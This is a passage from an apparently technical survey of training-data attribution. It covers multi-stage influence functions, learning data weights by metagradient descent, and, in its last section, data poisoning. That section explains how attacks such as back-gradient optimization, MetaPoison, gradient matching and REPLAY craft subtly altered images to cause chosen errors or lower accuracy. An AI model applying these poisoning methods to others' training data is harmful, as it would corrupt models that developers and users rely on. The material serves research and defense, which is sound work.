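The formula assumes that the fine-tuned parameters stay close to the pretrained ones. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared BLOOM-560m with BLOOMZ-560m and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b. The second model in each pair is an instruction-tuned version of the first. Fine-tuning moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original size. A penalty on this distance with strength $10^{-4}$ would add 0.018 to BLOOMZ's final loss of 1.61 and 0.005 to dolly's loss of 0.82.

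This supports the assumption that the models stayed close, but the formula also requires the fine-tuned parameters to shift with the pretrained ones as they would under the penalty, and the developers trained without this penalty. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum near the pretrained parameters and training reached it, the distance would be small, but pretraining would have no influence on the fine-tuned parameters.

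Bao and colleagues' main experiment tested whether the scores could identify the source of a fact. They asked BLOOMZ-560m questions such as where a particular person was born, and scored a collection of sentences, some of which stated the answer. A good method should rank the sentences that state the answer near the top. They averaged the results over three samples of 200 questions.

With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the multi-stage scores beat every alternative:

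- word overlap
- similarity between the two models' internal representations
- plain gradient products
- influence scores from the fine-tuned model alone

With damping of $10^{-4}$, the multi-stage scores differed only slightly from the last two. This is expected because heavy damping makes both inverse matrices nearly proportional to the identity, which leaves little more than a product of gradients. Even the best scores were far from perfect at retrieval.

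The damping value of $10^{-8}$ is hard to reconcile with the theory. In SOURCE, damping is one divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of updates. For plain SGD, that product would have to be 100 million, which no realistic fine-tuning run would reach. Adam's rescaling changes the calculation, but it seems safer to treat the small damping as a setting that helps retrieval than as a measure of how far fine-tuning went.

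A sentence can also state a fact without having caused the model's answer. The pretraining data contained 96.81% of the answers' key terms, but this doesn't establish that the model trained on the scored sentences, and Bao and colleagues did not retrain it without them.

The model dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, but according to the article they are not a Chinese tradition, and a similar cookie came from Kyoto, Japan. The article may still have strengthened the model's association between the cookies and China, or it may have had nothing to do with the mistake. The search also first selected documents similar in meaning to the query, so it could not have found an influential document on an unrelated subject.

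### How much survives fine-tuning

SOURCE doesn't need a penalty to connect the stages. It treats each stage as a segment, with the survival factor derived earlier for segments within a single run. For an example from the first of two stages, Bae and colleagues estimate the effect of removal as

$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)\approx\frac{1}{n_1}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\,S_2\,R_1\,\bar g_1,$$

where $n_1$ is the size of the pretraining dataset, $R_1\bar g_1$ is the displacement that the example has built up by the end of pretraining, and $S_2$ keeps the part that survives fine-tuning. Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $s$, the surviving fraction is $e^{-cs}$, with $c$ the learning rate times the number of updates.

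Take $c=10$, which could be 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. The last column of the table gives the corresponding fraction, $\alpha/(s+\alpha)$, under a distance penalty of strength $\alpha=1/c=0.1$.

| Curvature of the fine-tuning loss | Fraction that survives in SOURCE | Fraction under a distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
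| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Fine-tuning removes almost all of the effect of pretraining in the sharp direction (curvature 1) but leaves 90% of it in the flat direction (curvature 0.01). The distance penalty preserves almost the same share in the flat direction but about 2,000 times as much in the sharp one. This is because the penalty pulls the parameters back toward their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning, whereas an actual run only starts from those values. Multi-stage influence functions may therefore exaggerate the influence of pretraining where the fine-tuning data strongly constrain the model.

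The table shows the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, and the pretraining loss may have quite different curvature in the same direction. For example, fine-tuning on English customer emails may only weakly constrain the parameters a model uses for French. A French document from pretraining could then keep most of its effect on French queries, even after fine-tuning has overwritten much of what the model learned about English emails.

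Bae and colleagues tested the two-segment version on two image tasks:

| | RotatedMNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, 20 epochs | Cartoons, photos and sketches, 30 epochs |
| Second stage | Digits rotated by 30 degrees, 10 epochs | Art paintings, 10 epochs |
| Network | Three-layer perceptron | ResNet-50, already pretrained |

The queries were test images from the second stage, and the researchers scored only the first-stage data. They then retrained on random subsets containing half the data, with 20 seeds per subset. Influence functions and TRAK had to pool the two datasets. SOURCE had a higher LDS than the other methods on both tasks, and its scores from a single run usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs. SOURCE's lead in finding images whose removal flipped a prediction was also larger on the rotated digits than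 in the tests with a single, fully trained stage.

This is the best evidence here that separating the stages improves predictions for individual examples, because it comes from repeating both stages. However, the change between stages was fairly small, since the classes stayed the same and only the rotation or style of the images changed. On PACS, fine-tuning on roughly 2,000 paintings in batches of 128 takes about 160 updates. Multiplying this by an effective learning rate of 0.001 gives $c \approx 0.16$. An effect then fades by half or more only where the curvature is above about 4, so fine-tuning probably left much of the first stage intact.

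Two-segment SOURCE needs checkpoints and curvature estimates from both stages, but it needs training gradients only from the stage being scored.

### Crediting a whole stage

Attribution can also apply to a training stage rather than a single example. A developer may want to know whether a classifier would still rely on a misleading cue without one round of fine-tuning. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define a stage's credit as the difference between the query's value on the actual model and its value on a model that skips that stage's updates but goes through the later stages as usual.

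For the last stage, this needs no estimate, because the skipped version is the checkpoint from just before it. For an earlier stage, an exact answer would require repeating everything that came afterwards. Zhang and colleagues estimate it instead. They take the change that each update made to the optimizer state, carry it through all the later updates, and add up the results:

$$f(\theta_T)-f(\theta_T^{\text{skip}})\approx\sum_{t\in S}\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\big[M_{T-1}\cdots M_{t+1}\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)\big]_\theta .$$

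Here $S$ is the set of updates in the stage, $s_t$ is the optimizer state, $M_t$ carries a small change through update $t$, and the subscript $\theta$ selects the parameters. The method covers SGD with momentum and weight decay. Only the query's gradient depends on the query, so a developer can compute one vector per stage and reuse it across queries.

Summing the effects of skipping each update can greatly underestimate the effect of skipping a long stage. Suppose the single-number model starts at 0 and makes ten updates toward 4 with a learning rate of 0.5. It ends at 3.996, so skipping the whole stage changes the result by 3.996. But skipping any one update changes it by only 0.004, because the other nine still bring the model close to 4. The ten effects add up to 0.04, about a hundredth of the true effect. The estimate is better if the stage is short or the loss is flat, because the remaining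 updates then compensate less for a skipped one.

Zhang and colleagues report that they used their scores to identify stages responsible for misleading correlations in image classification and toxic text detection. They also used the scores to detect stages that helped a model generalize to new kinds of data and stages whose wrong labels harmed it. A score may rank stages correctly even if it greatly underestimates their effects, but the example above is a reason not to read it as the size of the change that skipping a stage would cause.

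### When pretraining changes what fine-tuning teaches

Dividing credit between stages assumes that each stage makes a separate contribution, but in the arithmetic experiments by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, what the model learned from the second stage depended heavily on the first.

One 86M-parameter model was pretrained on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic in either dataset. Neither model could solve any of the 200 test problems. Both then went through the same 800 updates on arithmetic.

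| Pretraining data | Solved before the arithmetic stage | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0 | 26 |
| Code | 0 | 130 |

Replacing web text with code made no difference before the arithmetic stage, but after it the code model solved 104 more problems. The effects of the stages therefore don't simply add up, since the difference would then be the same before and after. Without the arithmetic stage, the code model would lose all 130 of the problems it solved, and with web text in place of code it would lose 104. These losses add up to 234, so crediting each stage with its full effect would give them more credit in total than the 130 problems solved.

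Counting solved problems exaggerates this pattern somewhat. A model gets no credit for a nearly correct answer, so the two pretrained models could both score zero even if their losses on the answers differ. The effects might look closer to additive if we measured the loss.

Attribution within the arithmetic stage would not have revealed the role of pretraining, because it gave similar results for both models even though one learned much more from this stage. MAGIC's scores for short windows of the stage predicted retraining almost perfectly, with an LDS of 0.995 for one model and 0.996 for the other, and worked examples were strongly overrepresented among the most influential blocks. In deletion experiments, neither model solved any problems when trained without worked examples. Removing code traces harmed performance no more than removing random blocks, even for the model pretrained on code.

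Pretraining on code seems mainly to have made the skill appear sooner. In the deletion experiments, Lee and colleagues continued each model for 600 updates from a checkpoint before its rapid improvement. With random blocks removed, the web model solved 129.5 problems on average and the code model 160.5, a much smaller gap than the one between 26 and 130. The low score after web pretraining may also be specific to this setup. A larger model (152M parameters) solved 129 problems after pretraining on half a billion tokens of web text and 141 after a billion, again with 800 updates on arithmetic. The comparison between code and web text used only one model for each, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

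An exact derivative through both stages would capture some of this interaction, because changing the pretrained parameters also changes the gradients during fine-tuning. The approximate formulas capture less of it. In both SOURCE and the multi-stage influence function, for a model trained with SGD, fine-tuning can shrink a difference between pretrained models or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. Replacing an entire pretraining dataset is also a much larger change than any first-order method can be expected to predict.

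### What has been tested on language models

The evidence for language models is much weaker than for image classifiers, because researchers mostly checked the scores without repeating pretraining.

| Method | Language models tested | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage influence, frozen weights | ELMo, 94M parameters | Reading the top-scoring sentences |
| Multi-stage influence with EK-FAC | BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b | Finding sentences that state a fact, and individual examples |
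| Two-segment SOURCE | None | Retraining, on images only |
| MAGIC on the second stage only | 86M models that learned arithmetic | Retraining from a checkpoint in the second stage |

Chen and colleagues froze the pretrained weights of ELMo, an early language model, and trained a classifier to judge the sentiment of tweets about a Republican debate. They scored the influence of 1,000 random sentences from the pretraining data. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's record on cutting taxes, the most influential sentence was about Gordon Brown's recommendation to hand over security control in five provinces. Both are about politicians, but it is hard to see how the sentence would affect the prediction, and Chen and colleagues did no retraining to show that it did.

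Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on GPT-2 but scored only the fine-tuning data. Bao and colleagues could not compare their method with SOURCE because no implementation was available to them. Lee and colleagues planned to run SOURCE on their arithmetic models, but it was still processing the first segment when it exceeded their 24-hour limit.

A direct test would remove random parts of a language model's pretraining data, repeat both pretraining and fine-tuning, and compare the actual changes in the fine-tuned model with the predicted ones. None of these studies included such a test. The 86M models in the two-stage arithmetic experiment were pretrained on only 300 million tokens, so a test at that scale should be feasible.

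## Learning data weights by gradient descent through training

The derivatives used to compute attribution scores for one training run can also be used to improve the next. If, according to the metagradient, more weight on an example would lower the loss on some target data, we raise that weight a little. If it would increase the loss, we lower the weight. We then retrain with the new weights, compute a new metagradient and repeat. This is gradient descent on the data weights instead of the model parameters, and each step requires a training run.

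Suppose the single-number model starts at 0 and trains on 4 and then 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, which takes $\theta$ to 2 and then to 1. We want it to end at 3, so the target loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, which is 2 at $\theta=1$. The derivative of this loss is $-2$ for the weight on the 4 and $+2$ for the weight on the 0. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 0.8. Retraining with these weights ends at 1.44, and the target loss falls to 1.22, close to the 1.20 that the derivatives predict.

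### Adding and removing copies of examples

A developer often needs to choose a dataset for a fixed training program, which has no setting for fractional weights. Engstrom and colleagues therefore give each candidate example a count, the number of copies in the training set. Counts are whole numbers, so the target loss has no derivative with respect to them. To get around this, they train on the current counts as usual but add an extra term to the loss at one chosen update $k$:

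$$\sum_{x\in B_k}\ell(x,\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,\ell(x_i,\theta).$$

Every $z_i$ is zero, so the run itself doesn't change. But the derivative $g_i$ of the target loss with respect to $z_i$ gives the effect of a tiny extra use of example $i$ at update $k$. It exists for all $n$ candidates, including those with a count of zero, so the algorithm can find examples to add as well as examples to remove. One round works like this:

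1. Train on the current dataset, which is a random selection in the first round.
2. Use REPLAY to compute $g_i$ for the candidates, going back from the end of training to update $k$.
3. Pick a random share of the candidates. Add one copy of each picked example with a negative $g_i$, and remove one copy of each with a positive $g_i$ unless its count is already zero.

The random share acts as the step size. Each derivative holds only if everything else stays the same, so adding thousands of similar examples at once could do harm, even if each would help a little on its own.

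The third step also makes the dataset grow, because a count of zero can rise but not fall. In their image experiments, Engstrom and colleagues eventually held the dataset's size constant, adding the examples with the most negative derivatives and removing those with the most positive.

They placed $k$ near the end of training, at update 2,800 of 3,125 for an image model and 150 updates from the end for a language model. This keeps the backward pass short, but the derivative then measures the value of using an example late in training, while the counts apply to the whole run. An example that helps early and harms later could therefore lose copies even if its total effect were positive. The dog had this pattern of effects in the network that learned animals before dogs.

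### Gains on image and instruction data

DataComp-small is a competition in choosing training data for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The organizers fix the training program and provide a pool of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The score is an average over 38 tasks. Engstrom and colleagues beat the previous leader by about as much as that leader had beaten randomly chosen data. They had only about 80% of the pool to work with, because many image links no longer worked.

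The target data came from the training sets of most of the 38 tasks, separate from the test data. The selection was therefore tailored to these tasks and might help less on others. The competition equalizes only the compute for training the final model, while metagradient descent needed an additional training run for every round of selection. The result therefore shows that the pool contains better data, but it doesn't show that finding them this way saves compute.

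For instruction tuning, Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on data from a pool of 270,679 examples. They compared their selection with the full pool and with LESS, which scores each example by its estimated effect over a single Adam update. They tested the models on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and BBH, a set of 23 reasoning tasks.

| Training data | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.2% | 35.2% |
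| Chosen by LESS | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 42.5% | 36.7% |

The gain over the full pool is about 240 of 18,721 questions on MMLU, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and about 14 of 920 on BBH, which could be. This comparison did not match total compute either.

The main risk is overfitting to the target data. Engstrom and colleagues had only 57 target examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH, so for BBH they adjusted almost 12,000 counts per target example. With so many counts to adjust, the algorithm can favor training examples that happen to suit those 23 questions. The gap between the loss on the target examples and on separate validation examples did widen over the rounds. To limit overfitting, they used a random part of the target set in each round and chose among the rounds partly by validation loss.

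### Updating the weights during the run

Full metagradient descent updates the data weights only once per training run. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, divide the run into segments and update the weights after each one. They train through a segment, measure the target loss at its end, differentiate back to its start, and use the new weights in the next segment. After the last segment, they reset the model to its original parameters but keep the data weights.

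With ten segments, one pass through training gives ten updates to the data weights instead of one. Each derivative leaves out everything after its segment ends, as with an attribution window, but it is less likely to become unusable than a derivative through the whole run. In the largest runs, a tenth of training was about 120 model updates, similar to the windows over which MAGIC predicted the results of retraining well for the arithmetic models. Shortening the segments to one or a few model updates made the results significantly worse.

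Driss and colleagues tested the method on reward models, which score how good an answer is and are trained on people's choices between two answers. The main training set was 155,577 human choices from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. One target set contained 6,796 choices about science, mathematics and code, made by qualified annotators or automatic checkers. The researchers kept another 6,796 for testing.

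Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, about 15% below that of ordinary training. TRAK, the best of the methods that selected examples by attribution score, gave 0.619. A model that assigned equal probability to both answers would have a loss of 0.693.

Attribution scores did especially badly when Driss and colleagues kept only the top 10% of examples. The loss was 1.02 with TRAK and 1.74 with TracIn, far worse than guessing. The preferred answer was the shorter one in 81% of the pairs selected with TracIn, compared with 40% in the full dataset, so the reward model may have learned to use length as a shortcut. A score for removing one example also poorly predicts the effect of removing nine tenths of the data, whereas the weighting method recomputes its derivatives as the weights change.

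Their comparison comes closer to matching compute across methods than the tests by Engstrom and colleagues do. On 77,000 human choices, weighting needed four passes and about 58 GPU-hours to outperform every method that used less compute, and its test loss was then 0.635. On 30,000 human choices mixed with 10,000 from suspected bots, it needed five passes and 49 GPU-hours. With less compute, a developer would have done better with one of the alternatives. The comparison slightly favors the selection methods because it leaves out the compute used to search for the best share of data to keep.

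A developer with good target data could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed number of target choices between ordinary training and learning the weights. At every budget they tried, using 250 choices to learn the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. A small target set can therefore be more useful for weighting the other data than as a few hundred additional training examples.

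The method also handled poor labels. Driss and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Flash choose one answer from each pair, and it agreed with the human choice 68% of the time. In ordinary training, adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human labels did not improve on the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture gave the best result.

Data weights can be optimized for a target that would work poorly as a training loss. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues wanted reward models to rank chatbots in the same order as human votes did. Training directly on a smooth version of the rank correlation gave a correlation of 0.33 on held-out data, compared with 0.54 for the usual loss. Keeping the usual loss for training and using the rank correlation only to adjust the data weights gave 0.63. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) extends this by using metagradients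 to optimize the generation of new training text instead of weighting existing text.

Overfitting remained a problem even with thousands of target examples. When the target was 3,000 choices on expert-level questions, the first few weight updates lowered the test loss but later ones raised it. Driss and colleagues used a separate set of 100 examples to decide when to stop.

### Weights for data that arrive later

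A separate weight for each example is no help when new data arrive. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that computes the weight from the text. A fixed language model turns each prompt and its two answers into a vector $\phi(z)$ of 4,608 numbers, and the weight is

$$w(z)=\log\big(1+e^{\,a^{\top}\phi(z)+b}\big).$$

The logarithm keeps the weight positive. The chain rule converts the metagradient for each example's weight into derivatives for $a$ and $b$. The method learns only 4,609 numbers, however large the dataset is, and a new example needs no backward pass through training.

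The rule did about as well as separate weights on sets of about 45,000 examples. Driss and colleagues then learned it with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and applied it unchanged to models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and to the full set of 155,577 choices, most of which it had never scored. It improved on ordinary training at every size. This is more encouraging than the results of Lee and colleagues, whose scores for individual text blocks hardly agreed between seeds. A rule based on the content of an example can't fit as many of the quirks of one run. For the larger models, though, Driss and colleagues compared the rule only with unweighted training, so we don't know whether a simpler selection method would have done as well.

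Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, used a 50-million-parameter neural network as the weighting rule and applied it to pretraining. The network scores the texts in a batch, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Eight 400-million-parameter language models train on the weighted batches, and the metagradient passes back through two of their updates to the scoring network. The target is held-out text from the same dataset, so the network learns which texts make training on that dataset faster. Calian and colleagues then use the network to filter data by scoring more texts than they need and discarding the lowest-scoring ones.

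The best share of data to discard depended on how clean the dataset was. It was 75% for the Pile, 50% for a lightly filtered web dataset called C4/noclean, and 10% for C4, a more heavily filtered version. Low-scoring texts included badly encoded characters, scanning errors and long tables of numbers.

For models with 1 billion parameters, filtering saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to match ordinary training, after subtracting the compute used to score the texts. This figure excludes training the scoring network, which took about 58.4% as much compute as one ordinary run. Even at the maximum saving, training a single model would take about 12% more compute in total. Training two would take about 17% less, and the saving would grow with each further model. On C4, filtering brought only minor gains on average and made some results worse, so training the scoring network might never save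 compute overall there.

Calian and colleagues found that differentiating through four or eight updates gave about the same results as two, while Driss and colleagues found that differentiating through very short stretches of training worked badly. The tasks may explain the difference. Two updates may be enough to recognize garbled text, which is bad for almost any model, but not enough to identify which everyday conversations will improve judgements about mathematics.

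### Why a scoring network can push its weights to zero

Scoring networks can also fail during their own training. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) studies the objective from ScaleBiO, an earlier method that avoids differentiating through training by comparing two models. One trains only on the training data, and the other also trains on the target data. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much lower the second model's loss is on training example $i$. A large $\Delta_i$ suggests that the example resembles the target data, so it should get a large weight.

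The ScaleBiO objective maximizes the weighted average $\bar\Delta=\sum_i p_i\Delta_i$, where $p_i=w_i/\sum_j w_j$ is the example's share of the total weight. The derivative of this average with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial\bar\Delta}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\Delta_i-\bar\Delta}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A weight therefore rises only if its example has a higher $\Delta$ than the current weighted average. Suppose three examples have $\Delta$ values of 3, 2 and 0. With equal weights the average is 1.67, so the first two weights rise. Once the weights reach 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the average is 2.5, and the second weight starts to fall although its example is still useful. In the end the first example has nearly all the weight, and the scores no longer separate the second from the third.

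Du and colleagues keep the two models fixed in their analysis. If the models kept training on the new weights, the first example would probably become less useful as its share grew, which could slow the collapse. But in their experiments, the weights also shrank toward zero when the models and the scoring network trained together.

The objective also encourages shortcuts. If one feature of the text is easy to learn and predicts $\Delta_i$ fairly well, relying on it more strongly always improves the weighted average, so the network has little reason to learn subtler features. Du and colleagues' method, TESS, trains the network to predict $\Delta_i$ itself by minimizing

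$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(s(x_i)-\Delta_i\big)^2,$$

where $s(x_i)$ is the network's score. Each example now has its own correct value, so the examples no longer compete for weight. Once the network has learned what the easy feature can explain, only the subtler features can reduce the remaining error.

To test this, Du and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with unsafe examples and added an artificial cue that helped identify the unsafe ones in training but was misleading on new data. Late in training, TESS classified 85% of the new examples correctly, compared with 46% for the same network trained on the ScaleBiO objective.

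TESS also did well at selecting instruction data. Du and colleagues trained the scoring network on 50,000 examples, used it to choose from 197,000, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on those it chose. Accuracy on school mathematics problems averaged 23.9%, compared with 21.3% for LESS and 15.2% for random selection. On programming tasks, TESS beat random selection by about one point, or fewer than two problems. Training TESS took 13.4 hours, while learning separate weights for all 197,000 examples took 39.6 or 59.8 hours, depending on the method. Du and colleagues don't report matching times for LESS, so their comparison with it does not control for compute.

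The collapse does not always happen when a network or formula learns to weight data. Driss and colleagues' rule worked on new examples, and it used metagradients from models that kept training with the new weights.

### Looking a few updates ahead

So far, learning the weights has meant extra training before the final run. Deng and colleagues instead select data during the run itself. At each update, they draw more candidates than the batch needs, estimate how each would affect the validation loss $K$ updates later, and train on the best. The score for candidate $z$ at update $t$ is

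$$s_t^{(K)}(z)=\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z_{\text{val}})^{\top}\,d_{t+K+1}(z),$$

where $z_{\text{val}}$ is the validation data and $d_{t+K+1}(z)$ is the displacement that AdamW-influence predicts from leaving $z$ out of update $t$. A high score means that leaving the candidate out would raise the validation loss.

With $K=0$, the score covers only the immediate effect and misses the delayed effects of Adam's running averages. A larger $K$ includes these effects and overwriting by later training, but accumulates more error from the linear approximation.

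A lower learning rate reduces that error, so it should allow a longer look ahead. Deng and colleagues tried $K=2$, 5, 10 and 25 with a small network on MNIST:

| Learning rate | Best $K$ |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 |

The best $K$ grew as predicted, but only fivefold for a hundredfold drop in the learning rate. Since 25 was the largest value tested, a longer look-ahead might have been better at the lowest rate. The table gives developers a reason to tune $K$ along with the learning rate, but it covers only one small network, so its values may not suit others.

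Deng and colleagues also compared this approach with offline selection, which finishes a run, scores the data over the whole run and retrains on the best examples. Selecting during the run did as well or better in all four settings, which included fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on two instruction datasets with $K=2$. It also avoids the second run, but scoring the rejected candidates takes extra computation. They did not match the total compute of the two approaches. They expect offline selection to remain competitive when the run is short or the learning rate is low.

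### Past influence and future value

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that the examples with the most influence so far are not necessarily the best ones to show the model next. In the earlier example, the ten updates toward 4 account for everything the single-number model has learned, but an eleventh would move it by only 0.002. Conversely, some data become useful only after the model has learned the skills they build on. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a change to the data relative to the current checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training budget.

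This objection applies most directly to a developer who ranks data by their influence on a finished run and then continues training on the top of the list. It matters less for metagradient descent that restarts training from the beginning each time, because the model has to learn the same things again. Selection during the run avoids the problem by scoring each candidate on the current model. Learning a single weight per example, as in the method of Driss and colleagues, is an intermediate case. The weight responds to the model's progress while it is being learned, but its final value is the same at every stage of training.

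*LESSER* (2026) offers some evidence that selections go out of date. It tests a version of LESS that uses only the gradients of a model's output layer and scores every example on the model before fine-tuning. Across 20 combinations of models and tasks, the target loss improved mostly early in training, which is consistent with the scores becoming less relevant as the model changed. This version and the original LESS chose largely different examples, yet their batches pushed the starting model in similar directions. Many different selections may therefore work about equally well, and an example with a high score isn't necessarily essential.

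Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find general properties of useful data rather than to rank individual documents. As an example, they cite Coalson and colleagues, who tried to make language models less toxic using classical influence scores. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and the scores turned out to mix toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd words in harmless text. After correcting for this, Coalson and colleagues penalized only the toxic passages, about 2% of the text, and cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The passages they found with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters, but only on the same text collection.

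Reusing a property like this on new data could take little compute, but finding it takes compute that most comparisons ignore. Matlin and colleagues suggest counting that compute as part of attribution's budget and giving the same total budget to simpler methods, such as filtering by a quality classifier or by how predictable a text is. The simpler methods could use the extra compute to train longer or try more data mixtures. If attribution still doesn't produce better models on a new text collection, they would consider their position refuted. They report no experiments of their own, and none of the studies above ran this test.

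## Data poisoning computed through the victim's training

The derivatives that help a developer find better training data can also help an attacker find data that make a model worse. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a small share of the training data, for example by posting images where web scrapers will collect them, and the victim unknowingly trains on the result.

### Training inside an optimization problem

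Poisoning is a problem with two levels. The victim's training, on the inner level, turns data into a model. On the outer level, the attacker picks the altered examples $P$ that give the worst model:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal C}\;A\big(\theta(P)\big),\qquad \theta(P)=\text{the parameters after training on } D\cup P.$$

Here $D$ is the rest of the training data, $A$ measures how well the attack worked, and $\mathcal C$ limits how many examples the attacker may alter and by how much. The chain rule runs back through training as in attribution, but the last step differentiates with respect to an example's content, such as its pixels, instead of its data weight.

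Suppose the single-number model starts at 0 and trains on 4 and then 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, which takes it to 1. The test loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-0.5)^2$, or 0.125. The first data point has a weight of 0.25 in the final parameter, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that point is $0.5\times0.25=0.125$, and raising the point increases the loss. Changing the 4 to 6 takes the final parameter to 1.5 and the loss to 0.5. If the victim had trained on the points in the opposite order, the same change would have moved the parameter twice as far. Attackers rarely know the order, so they need changes that work on average over seeds.

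An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy sets $A$ to the average loss on clean validation data. An attacker who wants one chosen error, such as labelling a particular photo of a bird as a dog, uses an $A$ that rises as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. The victim can detect a large drop in accuracy with an ordinary test, but one chosen error barely changes the test results. Neither attack requires access to the model's inputs after training, unlike a backdoor attack, in which the attacker has to add a trigger to the input.

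### Running training backwards

Early attacks assumed that training had reached a minimum. This assumption leads to the same inverse Hessian as in the classical influence function, and it limited the attacks to simple models. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) instead differentiated through a short training run. To save memory, they recovered earlier parameters in reverse order rather than storing them, as Maclaurin and colleagues had done.

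They describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as reversible, but their algorithm only approximates the original path because it adds back the gradient computed at the later parameters. In the single-number model, an update from 0 towards 4 ends at 2, and reversing it this way gives 1 instead of 0. The error is smaller at lower learning rates.

The attack worked well on simple models. In a spam filter trained on 100 emails, an attacker with full knowledge of the system and control of about 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. In a test on handwritten digits, the attacker tried to make logistic regression read 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and hardly affected the other digits.

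Muñoz-González and colleagues tried the attack on only one deep network, a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones had no significant effect on it, although the same number raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but called for more thorough tests.

### Two updates ahead, averaged over many models

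In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker could poison deep networks trained from scratch. They found that poisons computed from a single network overfit to that network at that stage of training and failed on newly initialized ones. A more exact derivative of the same training run would not have fixed this overfitting.

MetaPoison unrolls only two SGD updates, but averages the attacker's loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. It regularly restarts these networks from new random parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps capture most of the gradient and that unrolling so few steps reduces overfitting. However, the calculation does not account for how later training might overwrite the poison's effect.

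The attack altered the images only slightly and left the labels correct, so a person checking the data would probably notice nothing. Altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images caused the chosen error in 40 to 90% of attempts, depending on the network and the classes involved, and hardly changed overall accuracy. An older method, which makes the poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal representation, never succeeded against networks trained from scratch.

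### Matching gradients instead of unrolling

An attacker who could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label would not need to differentiate through training, because the victim's updates on that image would train the model to make the error. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) imitate those updates with correctly labelled images that look normal. They alter the images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target, so that an update on the poisoned images also moves the model towards the chosen error.

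Gradient matching needs only one trained model, whose parameters stay fixed, and no unrolling. It aligns the training gradient on the poisoned data with the gradient of the attacker's loss by optimizing a normalized version of the gradient product used by TracIn. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the two gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training and the steps are small enough. The method enforces alignment at only one set of parameters, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. In a poisoned ResNet-18 run, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training.

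With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, gradient matching succeeded against ResNet-18 in 90% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, it caused the chosen error in about 80% of attempts with 0.05% of the images altered. Computing the poison took less than four GPU-hours, whereas by estimate, MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days.

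This success is possible even though simple gradient products often predict the results of retraining badly, because poisoning is an easier task than attribution. An attribution method has to rank many small effects correctly. An attacker needs only one set of changes that works, and can make hundreds of images push training in the same direction.

### Lowering accuracy with exact metagradients

Lowering overall accuracy is harder than causing one error, because a few bad examples have to outweigh what the model learns from the clean data, across thousands of test images. Engstrom and colleagues tried to do this with REPLAY, their algorithm for computing exact derivatives through training. They allowed the attack to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. Accuracy on separate test images fell from 92% to 78%. For comparison, they note that a single-layer network trained on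 clean data reaches 83%.

The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same setting. Its developers had reported a larger drop, but Engstrom and colleagues allowed only pixel values that a real image could have.

Gradient Cancelling first chooses the parameters of a poor model, then looks for poisoned data that bring the training gradient at those parameters close to zero. Training would then barely change a model that had those parameters, but a run from random parameters may never reach them. Metagradients follow the path that training takes, which probably explains part of the gap between the two attacks. The pixel restriction also handicapped Gradient Cancelling.

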